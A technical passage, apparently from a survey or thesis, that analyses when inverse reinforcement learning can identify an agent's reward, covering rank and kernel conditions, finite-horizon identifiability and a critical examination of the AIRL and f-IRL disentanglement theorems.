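For any γ below 1, the matrix γP − I has rank n, not n − 1. If f = γPf, then at the state where f is largest in absolute value, f equals γ times an average of its values. Its absolute value there is at most γ times itself, so it must be zero. This makes f zero everywhere, so the matrix is invertible. The rank drops only when γ equals 1, so taking the limit as γ approaches 1 does not show that f is constant for any smaller γ.

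A second problem is that setting the left side of the equation to zero assumes that b is zero, and so that the recovered reward is already correct. If we leave b free, the invertible matrix gives exactly one f for every possible b, so the averaged equation rules out no error in the reward. Using γ = 1 would not help either. If P − I has rank n − 1, the equation b = (P − I)f still allows an (n − 1)-dimensional family of errors, and the only constant error among them is zero.

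What limits b is that the original equation must hold for each action separately, with the same b every time. Averaging discards this requirement.

The example with the invisible third state passes the test, even though the reward in C can be anything. An agent with the original two buttons that presses button 1 with probability 0.711 goes to A, B and C with probabilities 0.428, 0.322 and 0.25 from every state. P therefore has three identical rows, and P − I has rank 2, as the test requires. The one-action world also passes if every transition is possible, and so does the alternating pair, although the agent's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward in either case.

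The test can also reject an environment where recovery is possible, as the earlier example of the junction and the two rooms showed. If the agent there has one deterministic action for each destination and chooses all three equally often, the destinations must have equal values. If it also has the same number of actions in every state, the rewards must be equal too, so the observer recovers the whole reward up to a constant. If each action instead leads to all three destinations with equal probability, P is the same but the behaviour is compatible with every state-only reward, so no test that uses P alone can give the right answer in both environments.

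### The argument from random matrices

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou treat P as random, because someone recovering a reward often does not know the transition probabilities, and ask how likely P is to pass their test. They draw each row of P independently from the flat Dirichlet distribution, under which every way of dividing the probability among the n possible next states is equally likely. One can generate a row by drawing n independent numbers from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and dividing each by their total.

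They prove that as n grows, with high probability, all but one of the singular values of P − I differ from 1 by an amount of order n^(−1/4) or smaller. The remaining one is exactly zero because each row of P sums to one, so P − I has rank n − 1. In simulations with 900 and 2,500 states, one singular value was zero and the rest were close to 1.

They extend the result to mazes with obstacles by setting some transition probabilities to zero. The proof covers only a limited number of affected rows, and in the simulations the singular values moved further from 1 as the total width of the barriers increased. They leave a larger set of known obstacles to future work. From their existing results, they conclude that decomposability is "merely a technical assumption" and that the conditions for recovering a transferable reward hold naturally.

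The theorem describes P − I under this distribution, but it does not support that conclusion. The singular values of P − I are close to 1 mainly because of the identity matrix. Each entry of P is close to 1/n, and subtracting the identity from the matrix whose entries are all exactly 1/n gives one singular value of zero and n − 1 singular values of 1. None of this depends on how many actions the agent has or how they differ. If all its actions had the same random transition matrix, P would be that matrix whatever the agent did. The theorem would still apply, but the observer would learn nothing about the reward.

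The flat Dirichlet distribution also describes these environments poorly. In a typical environment drawn from it, a single step can take the agent almost anywhere. In a grid of 2,500 squares, however, an agent that moves one square at a time has at most five possible successor states. Under the flat Dirichlet distribution, the chance that any five given states together receive at least half of the probability in a row of the transition matrix is about 1 in 10^740.

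We can repair the argument by drawing a separate random matrix for each action. The kernel condition then holds with probability one, as shown above, but recovery now depends on the singular values of T(a) − T(a0), which does not contain the identity matrix. For two actions and 900 states, standard results on random matrices imply that the largest singular value is about 0.09 and the second smallest is about 0.0001. The second smallest was 1.73 in the three-state loop and 0.017 in its slippery version. Recovery would be possible in principle, but tiny errors in the estimated policy or transitions would ruin some of the comparisons between states.

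In the first paper, Zhang and colleagues argue more informally that the rank condition is easy to satisfy in practice, because real data are noisy and complex and so exact linear relationships between the entries of P are unlikely. But noise in the data changes only the estimated transitions, which, as noted earlier, can pass a rank test that the true ones fail.

The later paper does not answer these objections, because it keeps the averaged equation and only adds a result about how often the averaged matrix has the required rank. It also attributes poor transfer in earlier experiments to the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm may well have contributed, but the paper's argument cannot rule out the environment as a cause. Ruling it out would require checking whether the actions in each task differ enough to satisfy the kernel condition.

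## Finite horizons and reachability in a fixed number of steps

So far the agent's task has had no end. The agent therefore faces the same problem each time it returns to a state, and its policy there never changes. If the task ends after a known number of steps, the agent's policy depends on how many steps are left, while its reward stays the same. An observer who also knows when the task ends can then compare several policies that all come from one reward. This can be enough to recover a reward that could not be recovered if the task had no end.

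Suppose the agent makes T decisions. It collects a reward at each one and, after the last, a terminal reward that depends on its final state. The observer knows the terminal reward, which is zero in the examples below. Because the total reward is now finite, the discount factor γ can equal 1.

### A deadline in the three-state graph

In the three-state graph, A leads to B or C, B leads only to A, and C leads only to B. Without a deadline, we cannot compare the rewards of any two of these states from a discounting agent's behaviour. We now add a deadline and assume that the agent has two actions in every state and a reward that depends only on the state.

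When the agent is in A and will enter only one more state, its log-odds of going to B rather than C are

γ (r(B) − r(C)) / λ

which gives the difference between the rewards in B and C. When it will enter two more states, B leads on to A and C leads on to B, so the log-odds are

γ (r(B) − r(C) + γ (r(A) − r(B))) / λ

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives r(A) − r(B), and the observer then knows the whole reward up to a constant. If every episode starts in A, the agent can return there after two or three steps, so episodes of five decisions include both choices.

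For example, let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and compare an agent that earns 1 in A with an agent that earns 0.5 in B. Without a deadline they behave identically. With one, they go from A to B with these probabilities:

| States still to enter | Agent that earns 1 in A | Agent that earns 0.5 in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.562 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.531 |
| 3 | 0.531 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| No end | 0.538 | 0.538 |

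The agents' probabilities differ noticeably only near the end of the task. They agree to three decimal places when four states are still to be entered, so someone who watched only the early part of a long task would learn little more than they would from watching an endless one.

The final decision also tests the state-only assumption. The agent's action at that point can't affect its reward, so it should press each button half the time. If it prefers one, either its reward depends on the action or the observer was wrong about the terminal reward.

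A deadline can even reveal the discount factor, which an observer of an endless task has to learn from another source. For the agent that earns 1 in A, the log-odds in the first three rows are 0, 0.25 and 0.125, and a state-only reward can produce all three only if γ = 0.5. For the other agent, the first three rows fit both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.57, so the observer needs the fourth row to choose between them. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, explain the same effect in economic terms, saying that time changes the value of continuing but not the utilities. They prove that, under a mild condition on the data, only a finite number of discount factors are possible if utilities are constant over time.

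### Rewards that depend on the action

An observer who knows the end date can often recover a reward f(s,a) that depends on the action too, as long as it does not change over time. At the last decision only the known terminal reward lies ahead. If that is zero, the formula for the reward becomes

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s, last decision) + v(s)

where v(s) is the soft value with one decision left. The agent's last choices therefore show how much better one action is than another in the same state. What remains unknown is one number per state, as it was for a single policy in an endless task, but now the earlier choices give information about those numbers.

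Suppose we add u(s) to the reward of every action in state s. With deterministic transitions, the agent's behaviour stays the same only if this adds the same amount to the total reward of every path it could take from the start. The question is whether any non-constant u does this.

Kim and colleagues call a reward weakly identifiable if behaviour determines the total reward of each path, up to a constant for each starting state, and strongly identifiable if it determines the reward of each state and action up to a constant. Weak identifiability always holds for a soft-optimal agent with deterministic transitions and a single starting state. Without discounting, the agent takes each path with probability proportional to exp(total reward/λ), so the ratio of two paths' probabilities determines the difference between their total rewards.

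Recovering individual rewards from path totals requires enough different paths. Kim and colleagues represent the paths as a matrix with a row for each path and a column for each state-action pair. Each entry counts how many times the path visits that pair. Without discounting, the totals determine the individual rewards when the matrix's rank equals its number of columns.

One sufficient condition for identifying the reward uses a graph whose nodes are state-action pairs. A node is t-covering if the agent can get from it to every node in exactly t steps. If a task is deterministic, some possible starting node is T₀-covering, and there are at least 2T₀ steps between the first decision and the last, then behaviour identifies the reward.

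When every node is reachable from every other, such a node exists if and only if the graph is aperiodic. If two cycles have lengths with no common factor, the agent can combine them to make any sufficiently large number of steps, so it can time its arrival at any node. Conversely, if the agent can reach every node in exactly t steps, it can also reach every node in exactly t + 1. It can therefore return to its starting node in either t or t + 1 steps, and because these numbers have no common factor, the graph is aperiodic.

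### Full access and full action rank

Cao and colleagues extend these results to random transitions and to any known terminal reward. They use two conditions, each defined for a given starting state and horizon T.

An environment has full access if the agent could be in any state at its last decision, after exactly T − 1 steps. Being able to reach every state at some point is not enough. Starting from A in the three-state graph, the agent can be only in A or B after two steps, but in any of the three states after three, so full access holds for every T ≥ 4.

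Cao and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that the reward can be identified only if there is full access at the observed horizon or a longer one. Full access fails, for instance, if the agent can never return to its starting state, such as the opening position of a board game.

The theorem concerns rewards that may depend on the action. A state-only reward can sometimes be recovered without full access. Suppose S leads to B or X, B leads back to S, and the agent never leaves X. If the agent starts in S, it can be in S only after an even number of steps and in B only after an odd number, so full access fails at every horizon. Yet four decisions are enough to recover a state-only reward. The agent's choice in S at the third decision shows how the rewards in B and X compare, and its choice at the first decision then shows how the reward in S compares with them.

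The other condition, full action rank, concerns how much the agent can vary the time it spends in each state. For every sequence of actions, list the expected discounted number of visits to each state:

visits to s = Σ γ^t × (probability of being in s after t steps), for t from 0 to T − 1

An environment with n states has full action rank if n of these lists are linearly independent. By Theorem 4, if the environment also has full access, the policy at every step and the terminal reward determine any reward that stays constant over time, up to an additive constant. This is because an invisible change u must add the same total to every sequence of actions, and with n independent lists only a constant u does.

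Full access does not imply full action rank. Kim and colleagues describe an environment where every action leads to a state chosen uniformly at random. After one step the agent could be in any state, but all action sequences give the same expected number of visits to each state. An agent whose reward is 10 higher in one state than in the others therefore acts just like an agent whose reward is the same in every state.

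Theorem 4 also states a converse, that the reward remains ambiguous with full access but without full action rank. This is correct for deterministic transitions, but for random ones it depends on what counts as an action. Suppose an agent in a lobby can wait or leave, and leaving puts it in one of two rooms by coin toss. Both rooms have the same two buttons, "stay" and "switch rooms". Any sequence of buttons chosen in advance gives equal expected time in both rooms, so at most two of the lists are independent, and full action rank fails for these three states. But the agent can see which room it is in and will tend to stay in the better one and leave the worse one, so three decisions are enough to identify the reward.

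The converse holds if "action" means a rule that assigns a button to every state, which a footnote in the paper allows. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) avoid the difficulty. They prove that a change in reward leaves the agent's behaviour the same exactly when, at every point the agent can reach, the expected total of that change over the remaining steps does not depend on the agent's next action.

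### How long the task must be

For deterministic transitions and a positive discount factor, Corollary 1 of Cao and colleagues gives horizons that are long enough. Let d be the number of steps the agent needs to reach the state farthest from its starting state.

- If the agent can stay in its starting state, d + 1 decisions are enough.
- If two cycles through the starting state have lengths R and R' with no common factor, d + RR' decisions are enough.

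If an environment is aperiodic and the agent can get from every state to every other, it has two such cycles, so some finite horizon is enough.

Suppose an agent moves on a 10-by-10 grid and stays where it is when it walks into a wall. From a corner, the farthest square is 18 moves away and the agent can stay put by walking into the wall, so 19 decisions are enough. If it starts in the fifth row and fifth column, the farthest square is 10 moves away. The agent can return to its starting square in two steps, or in nine by walking four squares to the edge, bumping into the wall and walking back. The bound is then 10 + 2 × 9 = 28 decisions.

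In the three-state graph, the agent can return to A in two steps or three, and both other states are one step away, which gives 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 decisions. Cao and colleagues use this case to show how the proof works. With γ = 1, four paths of seven states give these visit counts:

| Path | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C B A C B A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A B A C B A B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
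| A B A C B A C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A B A B A B A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

An invisible change u must add the same total to all four paths. Comparing the first two paths gives u(B) = u(C). Comparing the first with the last then gives u(A) = u(B), so u is constant.

The general proof starts from the shortest path to each state. The visit counts of these paths are independent, because if we order the paths by length, each ends in a state that no earlier path visits. But the paths have different lengths, and we can only use the agent's behaviour to compare total rewards over the same number of steps. The proof therefore adds cycles at the beginning of each path until all have the same length.

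These added cycles could make the counts dependent, as they do here, because the first and third paths have the same counts. The proof needs one more path, which returns to the starting state using a different combination of cycles. The first path in the table goes round the three-step cycle twice, and the last goes round the two-step cycle three times. Both take six steps, the smallest total that the two cycles can make in more than one way. In general that total is RR', which is why RR' appears in the bound.

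Neither paper's bound is tight for this graph. Kim and colleagues' bound gives 11 decisions, but five are enough because the paths A B A B A, A B A C B and A C B A C have linearly independent visit counts, (3, 2, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2).

The same bounds apply to random transitions if, in every state, the agent has as many independent actions as there are possible next states. The same condition made links alone sufficient in the infinite-horizon case. Where it fails, one can check full action rank directly, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With four moves and 15 decisions, there are about 270 million sequences that affect the visits.

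Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, avoid listing the sequences by treating the soft values at every step as unknowns alongside the rewards. For a grid of 25 squares and 15 decisions, this gives at most 1,500 linear equations in 475 unknowns. In a grid where each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise has a random outcome, they found that behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant from any starting square. In two other layouts, obstacles kept the agent from returning to some squares near its start, which left the rewards in those squares ambiguous.

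### Periodic environments

On the checkerboard grid, where every move changes the colour of the agent's square, no choice of finite horizon helps recover the reward. The starting square determines the colour at every later step. Adding one constant to the reward of all black squares and a different constant to the reward of all white squares therefore adds the same total to every path of a given length from that start, which leaves soft-optimal behaviour unchanged.

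Full access fails here at every horizon, because the agent can only be on squares of one colour at its last decision. When Shehab and colleagues removed from their grid all transitions from a square to itself, the reward was no longer identifiable.

The same argument applies to every periodic environment, and to rewards for anything else outside the agent's control, such as the weather.

### What the observer needs

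Cao and colleagues point out that the policy is harder to learn when the task has a deadline. In an endless task, a single long record can show the agent's choices in every state as many times as the observer needs. With a deadline, each episode contains at most one choice made with, for example, exactly two steps left, so the observer needs many episodes.

Discounting makes some reward differences harder to estimate than others. Suppose we observe the agent that earns 1 in A make 1,000 choices there with one state still to enter and 1,000 with two. The standard error is about 0.13 for the estimate of r(B) − r(C) and about 0.36 for the estimate of r(A) − r(B). The second is larger because we divide by γ² instead of γ and subtract one set of log-odds from another, which combines the errors in both.

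Estimating a separate policy for each step can require a very large amount of data. Shehab and colleagues (2025) did this for a 50-decision task on a grid of 25 squares, where the reward changed five times during the task. With 200,000 episodes, their method found an average of 1.1 of the five changes. It needed 8 million episodes, or an average of about 320,000 visits to each square at each step, to find all five every time. A constant reward would require less data, because detecting when a reward changes is harder than recovering one that stays constant.

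An observer who assumes a constant reward can also fit it to all the steps at once, without estimating each step's policy separately. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when the reward is linear in known features, the squared error of such a fit falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of episodes. A constant reward can be written in this form with one feature per state. Their measure of error gives less weight to differences in reward that have little effect on behaviour, so an observer may still learn those differences slowly.

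The results also require the observer to be right about when the agent expects the task to end. In the earlier table, each of the first three probabilities in the right-hand column equals the one a row lower in the left-hand column, and the pattern continues for longer tasks. An agent that earns 0.5 in B and expects the task to end at a given step therefore behaves exactly like an agent that earns 1 in A and expects it to end one step later. If the record stops one step before the agent expects the task to end, and the observer assumes the agent was planning only to the end of the record, the observer will find a state-only reward that fits perfectly but is wrong.

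Economists face this problem when a survey follows people for only part of their working lives. Abbring and Daljord note that their result for finite-horizon models generally requires data that include the final period. The exceptions are models in which a choice stops affecting the future state after a few periods, such as a model of a bus whose mileage resets to zero whenever its owner replaces the engine.

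The end date is often the analyst's assumption. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it is more natural to learn the horizon together with the reward. They found that when data are limited, a horizon shorter than the true one often gives better reward estimates, because a shorter horizon allows fewer policies and so reduces overfitting. This is a good reason to adjust the horizon when estimating a reward, but the horizon chosen this way may differ from the one the agent plans for. In the three-state graph, if the record stops one step early, both combinations of reward and end date fit equally well, even with unlimited data.

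## The disentanglement argument in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

In the previous sections, the observer knew the demonstrator's policy and the transition probabilities, and recovered the reward by solving equations. For a robot or a video game, the observer usually has only recorded demonstrations and a simulator. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) requires only these. Fu and colleagues argued that, under certain conditions, the reward AIRL learns equals the true one up to a constant and so remains valid when the transitions change. They introduced decomposability to make this argument.

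### How the method works

AIRL trains two models against each other. One is a learner, a policy π that tries to act like the demonstrator. The other is a classifier, which looks at a single transition (s, a, s') and estimates the probability D that it came from the demonstrator and not from the learner. Generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic samples such as images, use the same arrangement. In AIRL the classifier has a fixed form:

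D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / (exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s))

Training the classifier adjusts only the score f, because the learner's probability of taking each action, π(a|s), is already known. The classifier's odds that a transition came from the demonstrator, D/(1 − D), equal exp f divided by π(a|s). For example, if the learner takes an action with probability 0.2 and exp f is 0.6, the odds are 3 to 1 and D is 0.75.

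Training repeats three steps:

1. The learner acts in the environment and records its transitions.
2. The classifier adjusts f to tell these transitions from the demonstrator's.
3. The learner adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward log D − log(1 − D).

The reward in the last step equals f − log π(a|s). The average of −log π(a|s) is the entropy of the learner's choices, so the learner is maximising f plus an entropy bonus with λ = 1. This means it is learning to be soft-optimal for f.

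In an earlier design, the classifier judged whole trajectories, which made its estimates too noisy to learn from. AIRL keeps only the part of the trajectory's log-odds that belongs to a single transition. Kang points out that a correct classifier for a single transition would have to account for every history that could have led to it, which AIRL's does not. The justification is that AIRL's classifier still gives the learner the right objective.

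If the learner comes to match the demonstrator exactly, the best classifier can only guess, so D is 1/2 everywhere. Then exp f equals the demonstrator's policy π_E, and

f = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

This quantity is the demonstrator's soft advantage. It is also the log-policy reward from the two-button world, which kept rewarding button 2 after the buttons had swapped destinations. Fu and colleagues call it "heavily entangled" with the training environment. They therefore build the score from two functions of the state:

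f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

g is meant to become the reward and h the value. The terms in h are potential shaping, so any agent that is soft-optimal for f is also soft-optimal for g. Gleave and Toyer explain that g is not enough by itself. Even if the true reward depends only on the state, the score has to vary with the action or the next state, because log π_E does.

### What counts as disentangled

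Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a set of transition laws, if both rewards give the same optimal policy under every law in the set.

Whether a reward is disentangled depends on the set of transition laws considered. If the set contains only the training environment, every reward that fits the behaviour is disentangled. On the checkerboard grid, the invisible bonus for black squares is disentangled with respect to all boards where every move changes colour, but not if the set also includes boards where the agent can jump two squares. Fu and colleagues aim for rewards that are disentangled with respect to all transition laws.

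The definition is also all-or-nothing. A reward that changes one action's probability by a thousandth in one environment fails it, as does one that reverses the agent's preferences. Fu and colleagues mention that the definition could allow some loss of performance, but leave this to future work.

### The argument

The argument has five premises:

1. Training reaches the exact optimum, where f = log π_E for every transition that can occur.
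2. The true reward r depends only on the state.
3. The learned reward g depends only on the state.
4. Every action has one certain outcome.
5. All the states are linked.

The conclusion is that, for some constant c,

h(s) = V(s) + c and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c

Fu and colleagues prove this as Theorem C.1. With a state-only reward and certain outcomes, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). At the exact optimum, the score must equal it:

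g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

Now collect everything about the current state on the left and everything about the next state on the right:

(g(s) − h(s)) − (r(s) − V(s)) = γ (V(s') − h(s'))

If s can lead to either x or y, the left side is the same number in both cases, so V − h is equal at x and y. It is therefore equal at any two linked states. Since all the states are linked, V − h is a constant, which we call −c. Substituting this back gives g.

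The step from "equal at the successors of each state" to "equal everywhere" is their Lemma B.1. As printed, the lemma assumes that its equation holds for all s and s', which would make the links unnecessary. Gleave and Toyer restate it for transitions that can actually occur, and add the requirement that γ be positive. (Both papers make a sign error in the constants, which does not affect the result. Kang gives the constants correctly.)

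When outcomes are certain, the equation f = log π_E is the formula from Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues, with g as the reward and h as the value. In the three-state loop, AIRL's exact optimum would therefore return the rewards already calculated by hand, up to a constant. Kang similarly points out that the optimal score contains only the logarithms of the demonstrator's choice probabilities, which an observer could also estimate by counting. Adversarial training can estimate the reward without a model of the transitions, but it cannot recover anything that the behaviour leaves undetermined.

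### If training stops short of the optimum

Gleave and Toyer note that AIRL is not guaranteed to converge to the global optimum. For deterministic tasks without discounting, they prove only that if f is already the soft advantage of some reward and the learner is soft-optimal for that reward, the classifier's next update makes the demonstrations more likely under the model. But f need not be a soft advantage at any point during training, and people routinely use AIRL with discounting.

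*f-IRL* raises a similar objection. AIRL reweights transitions to estimate what a soft-optimal agent would do. The weights are correct only if exp f, the learner's policy and the demonstrator's policy all coincide, which happens only at the global optimum.

We can work out what g looks like before then. Suppose the learner's policy still differs from the demonstrator's, but the classifier is the best possible one for telling them apart. Its score is

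f = log π_E(a|s) + log(d_E(s)/d_π(s))

where d_E(s) and d_π(s) are the shares of the demonstrator's and the learner's transitions that start in s. The extra term depends only on the state. If the other four premises hold, h is still correct up to a constant and g absorbs the whole error. In a state that the learner visits half as often as the demonstrator does, g is too high by log 2, or about 0.69.

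During training this error is useful, because it draws the learner towards states it has visited too rarely. But it does harm if someone stops training early and uses g in a new environment. Fu and colleagues describe a related problem, in which the reward loses the training signal it gave earlier versions of the learner and becomes hard to optimise from scratch. To reduce this, they train the classifier on the learner's transitions from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

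### The entropy bonus

The exact optimum also depends on how heavily the learner's objective weights entropy. Once D is 1/2 everywhere, the reward log D − log(1 − D) is zero for every transition. A further entropy bonus would then favour a policy more random than the demonstrator's, so training would not settle at the demonstrator's policy. Fu and colleagues report an entropy weight of 1.0 for their maze task and 0.1 for their simulated robots. At most one of these settings can match the theory, which requires one particular total weight.

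Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim about entropy. They argue that AIRL cannot learn a disentangled reward if the learner uses soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm that adds an entropy bonus with weight α. In their Theorem 1, the learned reward contains the extra term

γα E[log π(a'|s')]

which depends on the old policy and therefore on the old transitions.

This term comes from their assumption about the demonstrator. They calculate the true reward's action values for an agent that does not care about entropy, and the learned reward's action values for an agent that does. If the demonstrator is itself soft-optimal with entropy weight α, the term appears in both calculations and cancels. What remains is the relation they derive for learners without an entropy bonus:

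r'(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s')] − f(s)

(Here f(s) is the difference between the two rewards' action values, not the classifier's score.) Their theorem therefore shows that treating a demonstrator as soft-optimal when it isn't leads to the wrong reward. It does not show that an entropy bonus prevents disentanglement when the demonstrator's objective includes the same bonus.

### If a reward depends on the action

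Kang shows that if g can depend on the action as well as the state, every choice of h has a matching g that makes the score exactly log π_E, just as any value function could fit a policy in Theorem 1. The separation between reward and shaping therefore comes from restricting g to states, not from splitting the score into two parts.

If instead the true reward depends on the action while g cannot, the exact optimum usually doesn't exist, because most policies are not soft-optimal for any state-only reward. For example, the agent in the three-state loop that is rewarded for moving chooses "go" with probability 0.731 in every state. The three states are interchangeable, so the best classifier gives them all the same g and the same h. Both actions then get the same score, so a learner trained on it chooses "go" half the time.

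Here the learner fails to imitate the demonstrator, so the observer can at least tell that something is wrong. If the bonuses for moving cancel around the loop, as in the earlier example, the learner imitates perfectly with the wrong g, and its behaviour gives no sign of the error.

### If some states are not linked

With several link classes, every reward in the family derived earlier can produce the same score on every possible transition, once h is adjusted to match. The classifier therefore can't distinguish between these rewards, and the one that training returns depends on arbitrary factors such as the initial values of g and h.

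Kang also requires every state to appear in the data both as a current state and as a next state. The opening position of a game never appears as a next state. The final state of an episode never appears as a current state if the record stops as soon as the agent arrives, so the equations can determine h there but not g.

### If outcomes are random

Random outcomes cause two separate problems. One is in Theorem 5.1 of Fu and colleagues, which is more general than Theorem C.1. Under this theorem, if a method recovers a state-only reward r' with the same soft-optimal policy as the true reward r, and all the states are linked, then r' is disentangled with respect to all transition laws. The theorem's statement does not require deterministic transitions.

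Their proof first derives, correctly, that

r'(s) − r(s) = γE[f(s')] − f(s)  for every action

where f(s) is the difference between the two rewards' soft values. The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the expected value of f at the next state must be the same for every action. The proof then concludes that f itself must be equal at all the successors of s.

If every action has one certain outcome, the expected value of f is its value at that outcome, and the step is valid. Otherwise the step does not follow. The earlier choice between a safe option and a gamble is a counterexample, since all its states are linked but two opposite rewards produce the same behaviour. Gleave and Toyer emphasise the word "deterministic" when they restate the theorem.

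The other problem is specific to AIRL. The exact optimum requires the score to equal log π_E(a|s) for every transition that can occur. But log π_E depends only on the state and the action, while the score also depends on where the agent happens to land. If action a in state s can lead to either x or y, then

g(s) + γh(x) − h(s) = log π_E(a|s) = g(s) + γh(y) − h(s)

and so h(x) = h(y). At an exact optimum, h must therefore be equal across all the possible outcomes of each action.

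This is a severe restriction. On a grid where each move has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the agent where it is, the same move can lead to the current square or to a neighbour, so the two squares must have the same h. Since moves connect the whole grid, h must be the same everywhere. The score then doesn't vary with the next state, and since g doesn't depend on the action, log π_E can't depend on it either. The exact optimum therefore exists only if the demonstrator chooses all its moves equally often.

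Gleave and Toyer reach a similar conclusion by comparing two actions. If both can lead to the same next state but the demonstrator prefers one, no function of s and s' can equal the soft advantages of both actions.

Even when an exact optimum exists, it can give the wrong reward. In the example with the safe option and the gamble, the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2 in Low, Middle and High. The demonstrator chooses each option half the time, so the score must equal log(1/2) for every transition. Each state can lead to Low, Middle or High, so h must be the same in all three, and therefore g must be too. AIRL would imitate this demonstrator perfectly but assign the same reward to every state. The example satisfies every premise except deterministic transitions.

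### What training finds instead

When no exact optimum exists, the trained classifier is the best approximation. Suppose that in the two-button world each button works with probability 0.8 and otherwise does what the other button does. The kernel condition still holds, so an observer who knew the policy and the transitions could recover the exact difference between the rewards in A and B.

AIRL does not. We can solve for the point at which neither the classifier nor the learner can improve, assuming that the difference between the rewards is small. With γ = 0.9, the difference in h is 36 per cent of the true difference in value, and the difference in g is 52 per cent of the true difference in reward. If k is the gap between the two buttons' chances of leading to B, here 0.6, the two fractions are

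k² for h, and k²(1 + γ)/(1 + k²γ) for g

Both equal 1 when the buttons always work. They fall towards zero as the buttons become less reliable.

The score is too flat because it depends on the agent's choice only through the next state, which does not reliably show which button the agent pressed. Kang derives the same effect for methods that minimise squared errors. Using the observed next state in place of an average over next states adds γ² times the variance of the next state's value to the expected error. This variance is smaller for a flatter value function, so these methods are biased towards one even with unlimited data. Near D = 1/2, AIRL's classification loss behaves much like a squared error, so it has the same bias.

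Fu and colleagues suggest that, in random environments, f can be seen as "a single-sample estimate" of the advantage. This is true of the correct solution, g = r and h = V, for which the average of f over next states is exactly log π_E. But the classifier scores each transition separately, so training it does not favour functions that are right only on average.

The variants of AIRL mentioned earlier, which replace h(s') with a learned estimate of its expected value, avoid this bias if the estimate is accurate. The kernel condition then replaces the premises that transitions are deterministic and states are linked, but the observer needs a model of the transitions, which AIRL does not otherwise require.

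### The converse theorem

Fu and colleagues also argue in Theorem 5.2 that, conversely, a reward r'(s,a,s') that is disentangled with respect to all transition laws must depend only on the state. They restrict g for this reason.

The proof uses an example with three states. In S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and both A and B lead back to S. The true reward is 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S. With γ = 1, an agent that maximises its reward keeps choosing a. It does the same if it receives the reward one step earlier, with 1 for choosing a in S, −1 for choosing b, and 0 in A and B. If we swap the two actions, so that a leads to B, an agent that maximises this earlier reward still chooses a and keeps returning to B, where the true reward is −1.

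The same thing happens to a soft-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 if the advance rewards are 0.9 and −0.9. Before the swap, it chooses a with probability 0.858 under either reward. After the swap, it chooses b with probability 0.858 under the true reward, but still chooses a with that probability under the advance reward.

A single example shows only that one action-dependent reward fails, but for soft-optimal agents a short argument covers every reward of the form r'(s,a). In an environment where all the actions available in a state lead to the same next state, an agent whose true reward depends only on the state chooses all its actions equally often. Under r', the log-odds of choosing a over b are r'(s,a) − r'(s,b), because the future is the same after either. The two policies match only if this difference is zero for every pair of actions, so r' can't depend on the action.

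The theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, as Fu and colleagues say before stating it. Without this assumption the theorem is false, because a true reward that depends on the action is trivially disentangled with respect to itself.

It is also false as stated for rewards that depend on the next state, because adding the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) never changes the soft-optimal policy. AIRL's score is g plus such a term, so transferring the whole score to a new environment should give the same soft-optimal policy as transferring g alone.

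### The same theorem in f-IRL

*f-IRL* applies the argument to a different method. The method adjusts a state-only reward until a soft-optimal agent visits each state as often as the demonstrator does, so it needs only the demonstrator's states, not its actions. It has no shaping function, which the paper presents as an advantage over AIRL. It also avoids AIRL's difficulty with random outcomes, since no score has to equal log π_E.

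The paper states in Theorem A.1 that, if the states are linked, a learned reward that produces the demonstrator's policy equals the true reward up to a constant and is robust to all changes in the transitions. The proof is a reference to Theorem 5.1 of Fu and colleagues, so the result has the same gap when outcomes are random.

The borrowed condition also comes from Theorem 5.1, which concerns discounted tasks without an end, whereas the f-IRL method assumes a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Under f-IRL's assumptions, links between states do not determine whether the reward can be recovered. The three-state graph in which only A offers a choice has two link classes, yet its rewards can be recovered from a long enough task with a known end. In a one-way corridor where the agent can also stay put, all the cells are linked, but a short task ends before the agent can reach the far cells,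 so their rewards cannot be recovered.

Matching the expected number of visits to each state is enough to match the demonstrator's policy if transitions are deterministic and the demonstrator is soft-optimal for a state-only reward. Each path's probability is then proportional to exp(total reward/λ), and for distributions of this form the expected visits determine the probability of every path.

In random environments, the method's update rule uses the same formula, multiplied by the probability of the chance outcomes along the path. This formula describes an agent that can make lucky outcomes more likely, which a real agent cannot do. Gleave and Toyer warn that models of this type are biased towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The update rule is therefore not exact for a soft-optimal agent when transitions are random, even where the kernel condition would let an observer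 recover the reward.

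## Experiments on reward recovery and transfer

A reward recovered up to a constant should work as well as the true reward under any transitions. But a reward that works well in one altered environment may still be wrong, because the alteration may not reveal the error. Most experiments on AIRL and later methods measure performance in an altered environment, so they test the theory only indirectly, and only as far as their tasks meet its assumptions.

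### Recovery in small random environments

In 2017, Fu and colleagues ran one experiment that directly compared the learned reward with the true one. They generated random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The agent starts in state 1 and receives a reward of 1 each time it acts in state 0, so the reward is state-only. They computed policies by soft value iteration, which solves the equations for V and Q by repeated substitution, so the demonstrator was almost exactly soft-optimal.

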